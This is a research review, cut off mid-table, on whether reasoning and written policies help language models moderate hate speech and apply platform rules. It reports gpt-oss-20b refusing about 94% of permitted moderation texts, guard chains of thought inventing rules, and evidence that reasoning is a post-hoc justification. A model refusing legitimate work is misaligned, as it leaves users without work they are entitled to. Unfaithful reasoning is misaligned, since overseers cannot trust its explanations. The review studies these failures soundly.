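| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42.2% | 2.3% |
| Worked examples | 51.3% | 3.5% |
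| Chain of thought | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| Second opinion with Wikipedia material | 75.0% | 3.1% |

Chain of thought caught considerably more hate than the plain question but nearly doubled the false positive rate. The second opinion caught more hate than chain of thought, with fewer false positives. Without the second opinion, the first copy never flagged a harmless text but caught only about 35% of the hateful ones, averaged over the six groups. The researchers did not test a second opinion without the Wikipedia material, so it is unclear how much that material contributed. The benefit varied by group. Compared with chain of thought, the second opinion raised recall from 56% to 79.2% on texts about Muslims but lowered it from 82% to 80% on texts about Black people.

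In a meme, the missing information may be in the picture. In *Tool-MCoT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B tools that read the text in an image, write a caption and list the objects shown, then trained it on reasoning that a larger model had written using the tools' output. On the Hateful Memes test, accuracy was 64.6% before training, 73.8% after training without reasoning, and 77.7% after training with reasoning and tools. Reinforcement learning raised it to 80.8%. On two other image datasets, training without reasoning added 22 to 23 percentage points, and reasoning and tools together added about 3 more. Because the study introduced reasoning and tools together, the extra image descriptions may account for some of the gain over training without reasoning.

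These tools describe images and don't look up facts, so any historical knowledge has to come from the model. In one example, the trained model recognized a building as a former Nazi crematorium and correctly flagged a joke about its smoke. But in its reasoning, it misread "doing o's with the smoke" as a euphemism for urination, when the phrase almost certainly refers to smoke rings.

### Training on written explanations

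Developers can also train a model on many worked-out cases so that it learns to make the inference itself. HARE, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system of this kind. *HateCOT* (Nghiem and Daumé, 2024) cites it as evidence that training on step-by-step reasoning based on human annotations can improve predictions. But in a later test in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), HARE reached an accuracy of 66.1% on SBIC, an English dataset, compared with 75.4% for GPT-4. Both had only five examples, so the test is only weak evidence of how HARE performs with full training.

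For HateCOT, Nghiem and Daumé had GPT-3.5 explain the labels of 52,137 posts from eight datasets. They gave GPT-3.5 each post's label and notes from human annotators, so its explanations justify a known answer. Training on these explanations improved Llama 2 13B's F1 by 27.9% on the mostly explicit HateCheck sentences, but by only 10.2% on Latent Hatred. The smaller Llama 2 7B improved by 23.9% and 10%. They compared these models with versions without this training, not with versions trained on the same posts without explanations, so the gains may come largely from the labels.

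Two further results suggest that the models struggled with the inference itself. Before additional training, asking the Llama models to explain their reasoning before answering helped on HateCheck but lowered their scores on Latent Hatred. After additional training on each dataset, three models' explanations named a correct target in 93.5% to 96.5% of HateCheck posts, but in only 44.5% to 51% of Latent Hatred posts. Nghiem and Daumé caution that annotators described targets more freely in Latent Hatred, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a model that misidentifies the target is unlikely to reconstruct the argument correctly.

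In *CARO*, Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) provide the comparison that HateCOT lacks. Their method trains a model to compare each post with similar cases. For each training post, they retrieved similar labelled posts and had DeepSeek R1 write a chain of thought that referred to them. If the chain led to the wrong label, they had R1 reconsider. A final stage of training rewarded chains that drew on similar cases. Once trained, the model has no database and makes up its own comparison cases.

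Wu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B in several ways and tested it on Chinese posts. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Training | All categories | Bias | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Labels only | 84.2 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| Labels and ordinary reasoning | 80.0 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| Labels and similar cases (CARO) | 89.2 | 81.2 | 74.6 |

Training on ordinary reasoning gave a lower average score than training on labels alone, while CARO scored higher than both. The content of the reasoning therefore matters more than its presence. The average also covers categories such as pornography and gambling, so the bias score is the most relevant to implied hostility. CARO's advantage may depend on training data similar to the test data. When Wu and colleagues trained another version on one English dataset and tested it on a different one, its bias score was only 2 points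 higher than the untrained model's (44.1 against 42.1).

### Different posts need different help

Implicit hate covers several kinds of post, which may explain some of these uneven results. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues divided it into three types. In shallow posts, the hostile meaning is easy to recognize, as in telling Black people to go back to the cotton fields. Targeted posts allude to a particular group or event. One calls the Atlantic "a big cup of bubble tea", which Wang and colleagues interpret as a reference to enslaved people thrown overboard. Context-dependent posts, such as a remark that a woman is "brave" for wearing something, are ambiguous on their own.

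Wang and colleagues matched each type with a method and then swapped the methods. The first was a small classifier. The second gave a small classifier an explanation written by a large model. The third asked the large model to infer the missing context, using a written guide that it had improved through trial and error. These are the accuracies on SBIC, with GPT-4 as the large model:

| Type of post | Small classifier | Classifier with explanation | Large model with guide |
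|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 81.60% | 75.24% | 88.83% |
| Targeted | 66.63% | 84.45% | 81.64% |
| Context-dependent | 66.16% | 71.30% | 80.93% |

On all four datasets in the study, the explanations worked best for targeted posts and the guide worked best for context-dependent posts, though the guide's lead was only 0.2 points on one dataset. This supports the idea that some posts require facts and others require inference. But the methods also use models of different sizes to make the decision, so GPT-4's general ability may explain much of its advantage over a small classifier. The second method also adapted to the test posts, without seeing their labels. A platform could not do this for a post that has just arrived.

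When a post's meaning depends on context, the system often has to guess that context. One post in the study reads, "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities." The dataset labels it hateful, apparently because it alludes to the persecution of a minority, but the system classified it as harmless. It could also be a friendly message to a child leaving for summer camp.

### Reading hostility into innocent posts

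Looking harder for hidden meanings can also lead a model to flag more harmless posts, as the results on ToxiGen suggest. Su and colleagues did not set out to measure this error, but they tested three models on a mixture of hateful and harmless arguments. Accuracy was 72.6% for GPT-5 mini, 62.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 55.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. If half the texts were harmless and the rest were the posts with disclaimers, these figures imply false positive rates of about 5%, 0% and 0.5%. The reported F1 scores are consistent with this assumption. But the harmless texts argued for welcoming or protecting a group, so they were probably easy to recognize as harmless. Sincere arguments for stricter immigration rules would have been a harder test.

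Background information can make a model flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones. In Brook and Markov's experiment, adding explanations caused the classifier to flag 187 harmless tweets it had previously passed, about 7% of the harmless tweets in the test. One warned that becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, ruins people's lives. The explanation described the movement's racist ideology, and the classifier seems to have attributed that ideology to the writer, much as models do with counterspeech. The explanations also caused the classifier to miss 158 hateful tweets it had previously caught, including an open call to kill all Christians. Brook and Markov suggest that a long, neutral explanation can make a hateful post look descriptive. Overall, the explanations corrected more errors than they introduced.

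Even the people who label the data can struggle to tell a harmless generalization from a hostile one. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 misclassified as discriminatory what they consider a harmless remark, that every Indian person the writer knows dances when music plays. Yet their dataset labels as biased a post observing that people instinctively associate Africa with poverty and disease, which could easily be a criticism of the stereotype. CARO compared that post with invented statements such as "Black people are all lazy" and also labeled it biased. A higher score on such data may partly mean that the model has learned to read hostility where the annotators did.

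If 100 of 10,000 posts were implicitly hateful and the error rates Gajewska and colleagues measured applied, the plain question would catch about 42 of the hateful posts and wrongly flag 228 harmless ones. Chain of thought would catch 59 and wrongly flag 446, or about 13 more wrongful flags than the plain question for each additional hateful post caught. The second opinion with Wikipedia material would catch 75 and wrongly flag 307, or between two and three more wrongful flags than the plain question for each additional catch.

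## Can a reasoning model apply rules that differ from one platform to the next?

Whether an extra flag is a mistake depends on the platform's policy as well as the post. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) attribute differences between policies partly to each platform's purpose. An owner who depends on advertising may restrict content that would annoy advertisers, while a non-profit community may care more about making its members feel welcome. Policies also differ in length. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) count 3,014 words for Bluesky, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta.

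A filter trained on labelled posts has to infer a platform's rules from those examples, without access to the written policy. A language model can read the policy in its prompt, but it may still rely on a general sense of what is offensive learned in training.

### From rule to label

Suppose someone writes, "Learn to aim, you clown." An esports chat forbids insults about gender and allows other trash talk. A shopping site forbids all insults, but lets customers quote them when they report how a seller treated them. (The post and both policies are invented.) A model that follows the policy would work in four steps:

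1. Find the rules that could apply. On both sites, this is the rule on insults.
2. Check the post against the rule's definition. "Clown" is an insult but has nothing to do with gender, so the post meets the shopping site's definition and not the chat's.
3. Check the exceptions. The writer is not quoting anyone, so the shopping site's exception does not apply.
4. Give the label, which is "acceptable" in the chat and "violating" on the shopping site.

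Most policies contain many rules. A post is violating if it meets the definition of at least one rule and no exception to that rule covers it:

violating = (D<sub>1</sub> and not E<sub>1</sub>) or (D<sub>2</sub> and not E<sub>2</sub>) or …

D<sub>1</sub> means that the post meets the definition in rule 1, and E<sub>1</sub> means that an exception to rule 1 covers the post. A model will miss violations if it overlooks a rule and flag acceptable posts if it overlooks an exception. It may also ignore the policy altogether, decide that "clown" is hostile and label the post violating on both sites. That label would be correct for the shopping site, but for the wrong reason, so a test that used only that site's policy would not reveal the problem.

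### Early tests with real rules

In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and compared its decisions with those of the communities' own moderators. For each community, they sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 that moderators had left up. In the median community, accuracy was 64%, precision 83% and recall only 40%. Accuracy was highest on r/movies, at 82%, and lowest on r/askscience, at 38.5%. Moderating a forum for expert answers often takes knowledge that the prompt didn't supply. The rules may also have been wrong for some comments, because the researchers downloaded them years after the moderators made their decisions.

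In three communities, Kumar and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.80 on r/movies, fell from 0.52 to 0.51 on r/IAmA and stayed at 0.19 on r/askscience. But the prompt also asked for a structured answer with the decision first and the explanation last, so the model may have done little reasoning before it decided.

Suzor and Nelson (2024), in *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*, tested GPT-4 on much harder cases. The Oversight Board reviews a small number of appeals against Meta's decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, and publishes detailed reasons. Suzor and Nelson split Meta's hate speech policy into a chain of smaller prompts, each covering one part, so that the model would not lose track of a long document. They report that GPT-4 could approximate the Board's decisions and explanations in almost all of the hate speech cases.

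This pilot study reported no accuracy figures, and its design made success likely. Suzor and Nelson revised the prompts until they worked on the Board's cases, and added some of the failed answers as worked examples. They did not test the finished chain on new cases. The Board's decisions are also public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. The study shows that a model can write a plausible argument from Meta's policy to the Board's conclusion, but not that it would reach the right conclusion in an undecided case.

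### Steps written for one definition

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested a fixed set of steps on a much larger collection of posts. Their policy was the definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, together with its list of examples. Many governments have adopted this definition, although critics argue that some of the examples concerning Israel threaten free speech. The prompt, which Patel and colleagues call Guided-CoT, tells the model to:

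1. break the post down to understand how the author writes;
2. look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotations and news reporting;
3. decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it;
4. check the post against the definition and its examples;
5. use these steps to decide whether the author's stance toward Jewish people is favorable.

The test set contained 11,315 tweets, of which human annotators had labelled 17% antisemitic. Each model answered 30 times per tweet, and the majority answer counted. The guided prompt raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 compared with "Let's think step by step". The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.57 with the policy and a plain question. Adding the generic phrase did not change its score, but the guided prompt's specific steps raised it to 0.66.

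Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. Every model needed steps 2, 3 and 5, but most may have done slightly better without step 4, the only one that mentions the definition. The definition stayed in the prompt, so the models could still use it. But the three useful steps concern tone, quotation and purpose, and would help under almost any hate speech policy. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models applied this definition rather than a general idea of antisemitism from their training. Without the guided steps, adding the list of examples to the definition lowered the scores of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B.

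The guided steps did not stop the models from misclassifying quotations. Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified, and a quarter of them were quotations or news reports. The models also flagged a misspelling of "likes" that happened to form a slur. Some of the errors were unavoidable, because the annotators could look at images, links and replies that the models didn't receive.

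### gpt-oss-safeguard

The models in these tests were general-purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two reasoning models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that the company had trained specifically to apply a written policy. Anyone can download them. The developer supplies a policy and the content to classify, which can be a single message or a whole chat. The model returns its chain of thought and a conclusion, and the developer decides how to use them. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts that discuss cheating, and a review site could use it to find reviews that look fake. A guard model would not already cover these categories because neither is a standard harm.

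OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It gave the model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its judgments matched those of human experts. The company tested the public models in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the hardest test, a model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The other two tests used a collection of posts that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot:

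| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | 2022 collection (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

An accuracy of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on individual policies. If each input came with five policies and the errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time would get all five right about 46% of the time. On the same assumptions, the base model's 32.5% corresponds to about 80% per policy. The base models are also reasoning models, so the table measures the effect of the additional training, not of the reasoning.

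OpenAI states three main limits. A conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate. The models are too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. The chain of thought can also contain invented material, including rules that are not in the developer's policy, because OpenAI did not train it directly.

Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, but more effort does not necessarily improve the result. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller model on chatbot prompts, using policies that language models had written from existing safety categories. F1 was 86.7 at low effort, 86.6 at medium and 77.7 at high. The average over five standard safety tests followed the same pattern (91.2, 90.6 and 82.8). At high effort, the model wrote about eight times as much text as at low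 effort in the chatbot prompt test. The longer reasoning may have led the model to wrong verdicts, or a length limit may have cut off some answers before the verdict.

### The GMP benchmark

When a policy matches a model's habits, a test can't show which of the two the model is following. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Generalized Moderation Policy benchmark, which includes policies that conflict with those habits. In one example, a user asks a health forum about pain during masturbation. The forum permits sexual topics, but a model that goes by the subject instead of the policy will flag the question as sexual content.

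The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a model has to find every violation in a text, choosing from 12 categories such as insult, religion and drug abuse. It contains 1,400 texts, 980 of which contain violations, and 81% of those fall into at least two categories. Many are artificial, because the researchers had a language model merge short, related texts into longer ones.

The second task tests changing rules on 2,000 texts. Dong and colleagues describe each violation as an action directed at a target, such as hate about nationality or an insult about gender. They then wrote four sets of rules. Anything that a set does not forbid is allowed:

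| Setting | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| News livestream comments | Hate about nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination by social class; any immoral behavior |
| Esports live chat | Hate about sexual orientation or religion; insults about gender; discrimination over disability |
| Shopping reviews | Any insult; any immoral behavior; hate about nationality or sexual orientation |
| Coding discussions | Prejudice about gender or nationality; insults about physical appearance; any hate |

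Three language models, DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, labelled the texts. The researchers used the majority label, and human experts settled the cases in which all three labels differed. For the second task, the researchers repeated the labelling under each set of rules.

The test covered more than 20 models from 2025 and earlier. On the first task, they found common violations much more reliably than rare ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro F1, which pools all labels so that frequent categories dominate, but only 0.54 on macro F1, which weights every category equally. Some categories have few examples (34 for drug abuse), so a few errors can noticeably shift the macro score.

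On the second task, Dong and colleagues conclude that models often prohibit messages that the rules allow. They point to the esports chat, where crude insults are mostly allowed and GPT-4.1's precision was only 0.51, compared with 0.72 under the shopping rules. They suggest that the model reacted to offensive words instead of applying the rules.

This explanation is plausible, but the drop in precision does not prove it. The shopping rules forbid all insults, and general insults are the most common label in the data, so far more texts break the shopping rules than the esports rules. That difference alone lowers precision under the esports rules. If half the texts broke the shopping rules and a fifth broke the esports rules, the precision of a model with the same recall and false positive rate in both settings would fall from 0.72 to about 0.39. GPT-4.1's precision under the esports rules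 was higher than that. A direct test would measure how often models flag the insults that the esports rules allow.

Dong and colleagues had to exclude two OpenAI models that often refused to respond, the clearest case of trained behavior overriding instructions. The model gpt-oss-20b, on which the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard is based, refused about 94% of the texts under three of the four rule sets, usually by returning an empty answer. The larger gpt-oss-120b refused 38% to 46% under the same three sets. The refusals depend on the setup, since Kazemi Rad and colleagues obtained an F1 of 85.9 from gpt-oss-20b on their changing policies.

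### Thinking on and off

Two of the models in the benchmark, DeepSeek-v3.1 and GLM-4.5, have a thinking mode, a setting that makes the model write a chain of thought before it answers. Dong and colleagues ran both models with the mode on and off:

| Measure | DeepSeek-v3.1, off | DeepSeek-v3.1, on | GLM-4.5, off | GLM-4.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violations: micro F1 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
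| All violations: macro F1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| All violations: share of labels found | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Changing rules: average F1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Thinking made both models worse at listing every violation. With thinking on, DeepSeek-v3.1 found 63% of the labels in a violating text, down from 86%. Dong and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought can lead a model away from the literal instructions, and recommend switching thinking off for rule-based moderation.

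That advice doesn't fit DeepSeek-v3.1's result on the second task, where thinking raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.65. The rules change in this task, so it is the closer match to a platform applying its own policy. Thinking lowered GLM-4.5's F1 by 0.02 on the same task. One model improved and the other declined slightly, so the experiment doesn't support general advice about using thinking when rules change.

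DeepSeek-v3.1 also helped label the data, so the labels may favor the answers it gives in whichever mode it used for labelling, thinking or non-thinking. This could explain why its score on the first task fell three times as far as GLM-4.5's. It can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4.5's score also fell and that model had no part in the labelling.

*AdaGuard* may help explain why results vary so much between models. Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained two small models to decide, for each rule in a policy, whether to write out their reasoning. Whenever a model did, the researchers also had it judge the same case without reasoning. By the end of training, reasoning had corrected about 23% of one model's verdicts and made about 17% wrong that had been right. The other model's figures were 20% and 18%. Some of these changes are probably random, because two answers without reasoning would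 also sometimes differ. Still, a small net gain can result from many changes in both directions, and a slightly different model or set of rules could turn it into a loss.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt had a more consistent effect. Across six models, it raised average F1 by 0.03 on the changing rules and by 0.07 under the rules for coding discussions, but made almost no difference to the first task.

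### A real policy in more and less detail

The rule sets in *GMP* are only a few lines long. Majumdar and colleagues gave newer models Bluesky's policy and varied how much of it each prompt included. The shortest prompt contained only the names and descriptions of the labels, such as "rude" or "intolerance". Longer versions added the principles behind the policy, detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts, or both. Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, the service behind Bluesky's automated labels.

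With only the label descriptions, the models flagged many more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged, brought them closer to human judgment, and improved F1 by up to 25%, so the models clearly do use the rules they are given.

On a random sample of about 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. The recall figures suggest that only 24 of the posts broke the rules. If so, Gemini 3.5 would have caught 16 of them and wrongly flagged about 13 other posts, while Bluesky's system would have caught 3 and wrongly flagged none. GPT-5.6, with a recall of 0.58, would have caught 14 but wrongly flagged about 31.

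Guard models were much harder to steer. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose comparison model, scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a newer guard model trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts under Bluesky's policy, compared with 10% for its general-purpose counterpart. Training a model to recognize harm seems to have strengthened tendencies that a policy in the prompt could only partly change.

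### Following a policy or reciting it

A model can cite the right rule in its reasoning even if it would have given the same label without that rule. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions on posts Bluesky had already moderated. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each left about half of the 177 rules uncited. That alone doesn't show that the models neglected those rules, because many of them may not have applied to those posts.

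A better test is to change the policy and keep the content the same. The label should change if the new policy treats that content differently, and stay the same if only the policy's wording or order has changed. A model that repeats the policy without applying it will keep the old label when it should change, and one that reacts to superficial features of the text will change the label when it shouldn't.

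In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that violated a policy and made it acceptable by deleting only the rule it violated. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases without thinking and in 82% with thinking. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to accept custom policies, did so in only 36%. The two Qwen figures may not be directly comparable, because without thinking the model's F1 under the full policy was only 0.27, so it probably flagged few of the violations and had fewer verdicts to change.

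Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules without changing their content. Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict 80% of the time without thinking and 89% with thinking. DynaGuard-8B was the most accurate model when the rules were in their original order, at 82%, but dropped to 74% when they were shuffled, so testing it only on the original order would overestimate its accuracy.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. One policy allows nudity in medical or educational material, while another, for families, forbids it everywhere, so the same anatomical picture should pass under the first but not the second. The paper's policy shift score, from 0 to 100, gives credit only when a model handles such a change correctly. Thinking raised the score from 18.6 to 29.8 for Qwen3.5-35B and from 4.4 to 17.8 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. These are large relative gains,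 but both models still failed most of the time. The smaller model's ordinary F1 fell from 47.4 to 31.6 even though its accuracy rose, so judged by F1 alone, thinking would have appeared to make it worse.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) examined both halves of the test, using models that judge whether an AI agent has acted safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". Rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the same prompt. These figures show a much stronger response to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond to both with comparable strength. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge they tested, showed no extra changes after rewording.

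Moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front disrupted three of the four smaller judges more than any other rewording did. This should make no difference in the four-step procedure, because the third step applies the same exceptions wherever they appear. A platform that uses one of these models should therefore retest its policy after reorganizing the text, even if no rule has changed.

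Tests by Li and colleagues and by Song and colleagues suggest that thinking helps a model respond to the policy it is given. Training can help much more. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of policies that give opposite answers for the same image, so that recognizing a risky image was not enough to get both right. Training raised the model's policy shift score from 4.8 to 72.1. The trained model scored 70.4 on policies it had not seen in training, and it gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Chakrabarti and colleagues had earlier trained their text model, CoPE, on "contradictory examples", also to teach it to interpret policies rather than memorize them.

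## Is it the written reasoning that raises accuracy, and what does it cost?

Training alone can produce a large improvement, as it did for Song and colleagues' image model. Researchers usually also changed the model, its training data or the prompt when they added reasoning, so most reported gains from chains of thought are hard to interpret.

GuardReasoner, a guard model from 2025, writes a chain of thought before its labels. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports that GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 83.8 out of 100 across ten tests, compared with 75.6 for Llama Guard 3, which is the same size and answers directly. But GuardReasoner's training data came from four collections whose test sets supply five of the ten tests, and a model that answers directly would also benefit from such training. WildGuard, a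 slightly smaller direct classifier trained on one of those collections, averaged 82.5.

### Removing only the reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran a same-base comparison in June 2026 on GuardReasoner's own training data. The data contain 127,465 examples, each with a written chain of thought and three labels: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot complied or refused, and whether its reply is harmful. Na trained one version of Llama-3.2-1B to write the chain and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. The data, optimizer and training schedule were the same for both. Na trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 13 public test sets. These are the average F1 scores, out of 100:

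| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The difference of 0.07 for Llama is well within the variation between runs, so the reasoning had no measurable effect. T5, an older design, scored seven points lower with reasoning. Na suspects that T5 recovers poorly from its own mistakes when generating long text, and treats this result only as supporting evidence.

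ModernBERT reads the whole text at once and outputs the three labels, so it can't write a chain of thought. Na released the trained version as LeanGuard. ModernBERT's high score shows that a small classifier can be enough for these tests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because ModernBERT and Llama differ in design and original training.

The released GuardReasoner-1B, which had additional training on hard cases, scored 82.05 on the same tests, 0.63 more than the labels-only Llama, which was trained on a single pass through the data. Na's conclusion also covers 3-billion-parameter models, but the evidence there is weaker because it compares GuardReasoner-3B (82.50) with LeanGuard, not with a labels-only version of the same model.

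Na also argues that a reasoning guard is not more robust. When Na corrupted 30% of the training labels, LeanGuard's F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. But Na did not train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so the experiment can't show which kind of model is more robust to them.

### What a chain can add to a post

A model writes its chain of thought from the post, so the chain can't contain new evidence about the case. In the notation of information theory,

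I(Y; R | X) = 0

where X is the post, R the chain and Y the correct label. The equation means that the chain reveals nothing more about the correct label to someone who already has the post and everything the model knows. This is why reasoning can't replace missing context, such as who wrote the post.

A chain could still make the label easier to compute. The number 8,051 determines its factors, but few people can see at a glance that it is 83 × 97. Trying one division after another on paper finds them without adding any information. Similarly, a model that classifies directly has a fixed number of internal layers in which to reach the label. Each word of a chain gives it another pass through those layers, and later passes can use what it has already written. Na accepts this point, so the equation alone does not show that reasoning is useless. Whether reasoning helps depends on whether moderation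 decisions require several steps.

In Na's tests, written reasoning mostly did not raise accuracy. A single score taken from LeanGuard's internal representation ranked a harmful text above a harmless one about 93% of the time. Na connects this to *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2025), which found that chain of thought gives large gains almost only on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

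*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of task directly by switching reasoning on and off in the same models, including the reasoning model QwQ-32B. When QwQ checked whether a source passage supported an answer, reasoning raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5% on financial questions but lowered it from 89.6% to 83.7% on biomedical ones. On DROP, a reading test that requires operations on facts scattered through a passage, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 80.4%. When QwQ judged whether chatbot prompts and replies were safe, reasoning hardly changed its average accuracy (80.4% without, 80.6% with).

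### Do different chains lead to different verdicts?

To find out why reasoning had so little effect, Na had the reasoning guard write several new chains for the same inputs and took the majority verdict. This changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the verdict is in effect settled before the guard writes its reasoning, and that the chain is mostly a justification added afterward, which researchers call post-hoc rationalization.

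The low rate of change does not prove this. The verdict may stay the same because it doesn't depend on the chain, or because the model writes much the same chain every time. Similarly, someone may need paper to multiply 83 by 97, even though they get the same product each of the five times they do it.

Na's second test examined the guard's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Na trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognize the verdict from the state just before the guard gives it, then applied the probe to earlier points in the chain. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. This is better evidence for an early decision, because much of the chain did not yet exist at the first point. But 0.67 is modest, and a probe can detect information that the model does not use for its verdict.

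Chegini and colleagues found a different pattern when they stopped a chain after each token (a word or part of a word) and measured the probability of the label "unsafe". For one harmless message to a chatbot, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as the chain grew. The average across all the harmless texts that the models ended up flagging also rose steadily. Some of that rise is inevitable, since the researchers selected texts whose final probability was high. Still, the verdicts were not all fixed at the start of the chain.

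Reasoning also changed the verdicts of Llama-3-8B, which had no special training in moderation. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts. With reasoning, it got 705 of these right but wrongly flagged 63 others that it had cleared before. Reasoning made the model more lenient overall, yet its average accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. If the counts cover the same tests as the averages, the model must have missed roughly 970 more harmful texts when it reasoned.

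Na's reasoning guard may have given such stable verdicts because of how it was trained. Each reasoning chain in its training data supported a label that was already known, so the guard had no examples of a chain that overturned an initial verdict.

### Where reasoning may matter more

LeanGuard's result comes from small models and standard tests of chatbot prompts and replies. LeanGuard needed only the first 512 tokens of a text, or a few hundred words, to match GuardReasoner-1B. The comparison also covers only models fine-tuned on labelled examples, with or without reasoning, and not a large model that receives a new policy in its prompt. Na expects chains of thought to help more when a policy has several steps, when rules interact, or when the model has to look something up.

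An earlier same-base comparison supports part of this prediction. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on one safety dataset in several ways. They then tested it on standard benchmarks and on custom policies that it had not seen in training. The F1 scores run from 0 to 1:

| Training and use | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
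| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Mixed training, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Mixed training, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard benchmarks, full reasoning added less than 0.01, close to Na's result. On custom policies it added 0.033, almost all of it from a test whose policies can contradict what the model learned in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game. F1 on that test rose from 0.818 to 0.882. On the other custom test, which is closer to the training data, F1 rose only from 0.871 to 0.876.

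A model trained on half its examples with written reasoning and half without beat one trained only on labels, even when it wrote no reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from learning from written explanations. Reasoning can hurt when rules change, as it did for one of the two models with a thinking mode in the GMP benchmark.

Large models that rely on a prompt may gain more from chain of thought than trained guards do. Sai and colleagues report that it raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 74.2 to 80.6 on chatbot prompts and from 65.9 to 74.3 on replies. Written reasoning may help a model that wasn't trained for moderation work out what each test counts as harmful. The comparison isolates the effect of reasoning only if the two prompts were otherwise the same, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

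Ludwig and Altmann, in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, tested prompts on social media posts. In this competition task, a system had to sort German tweets into four classes: calls to overthrow the government, agitation against the democratic order, legitimate criticism, and everything else. Every prompt except the one with separate questions defined the classes. These are the F1 scores on 200 posts, 50 from each class:

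| Prompt | Phi-4 | Command-R+ | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
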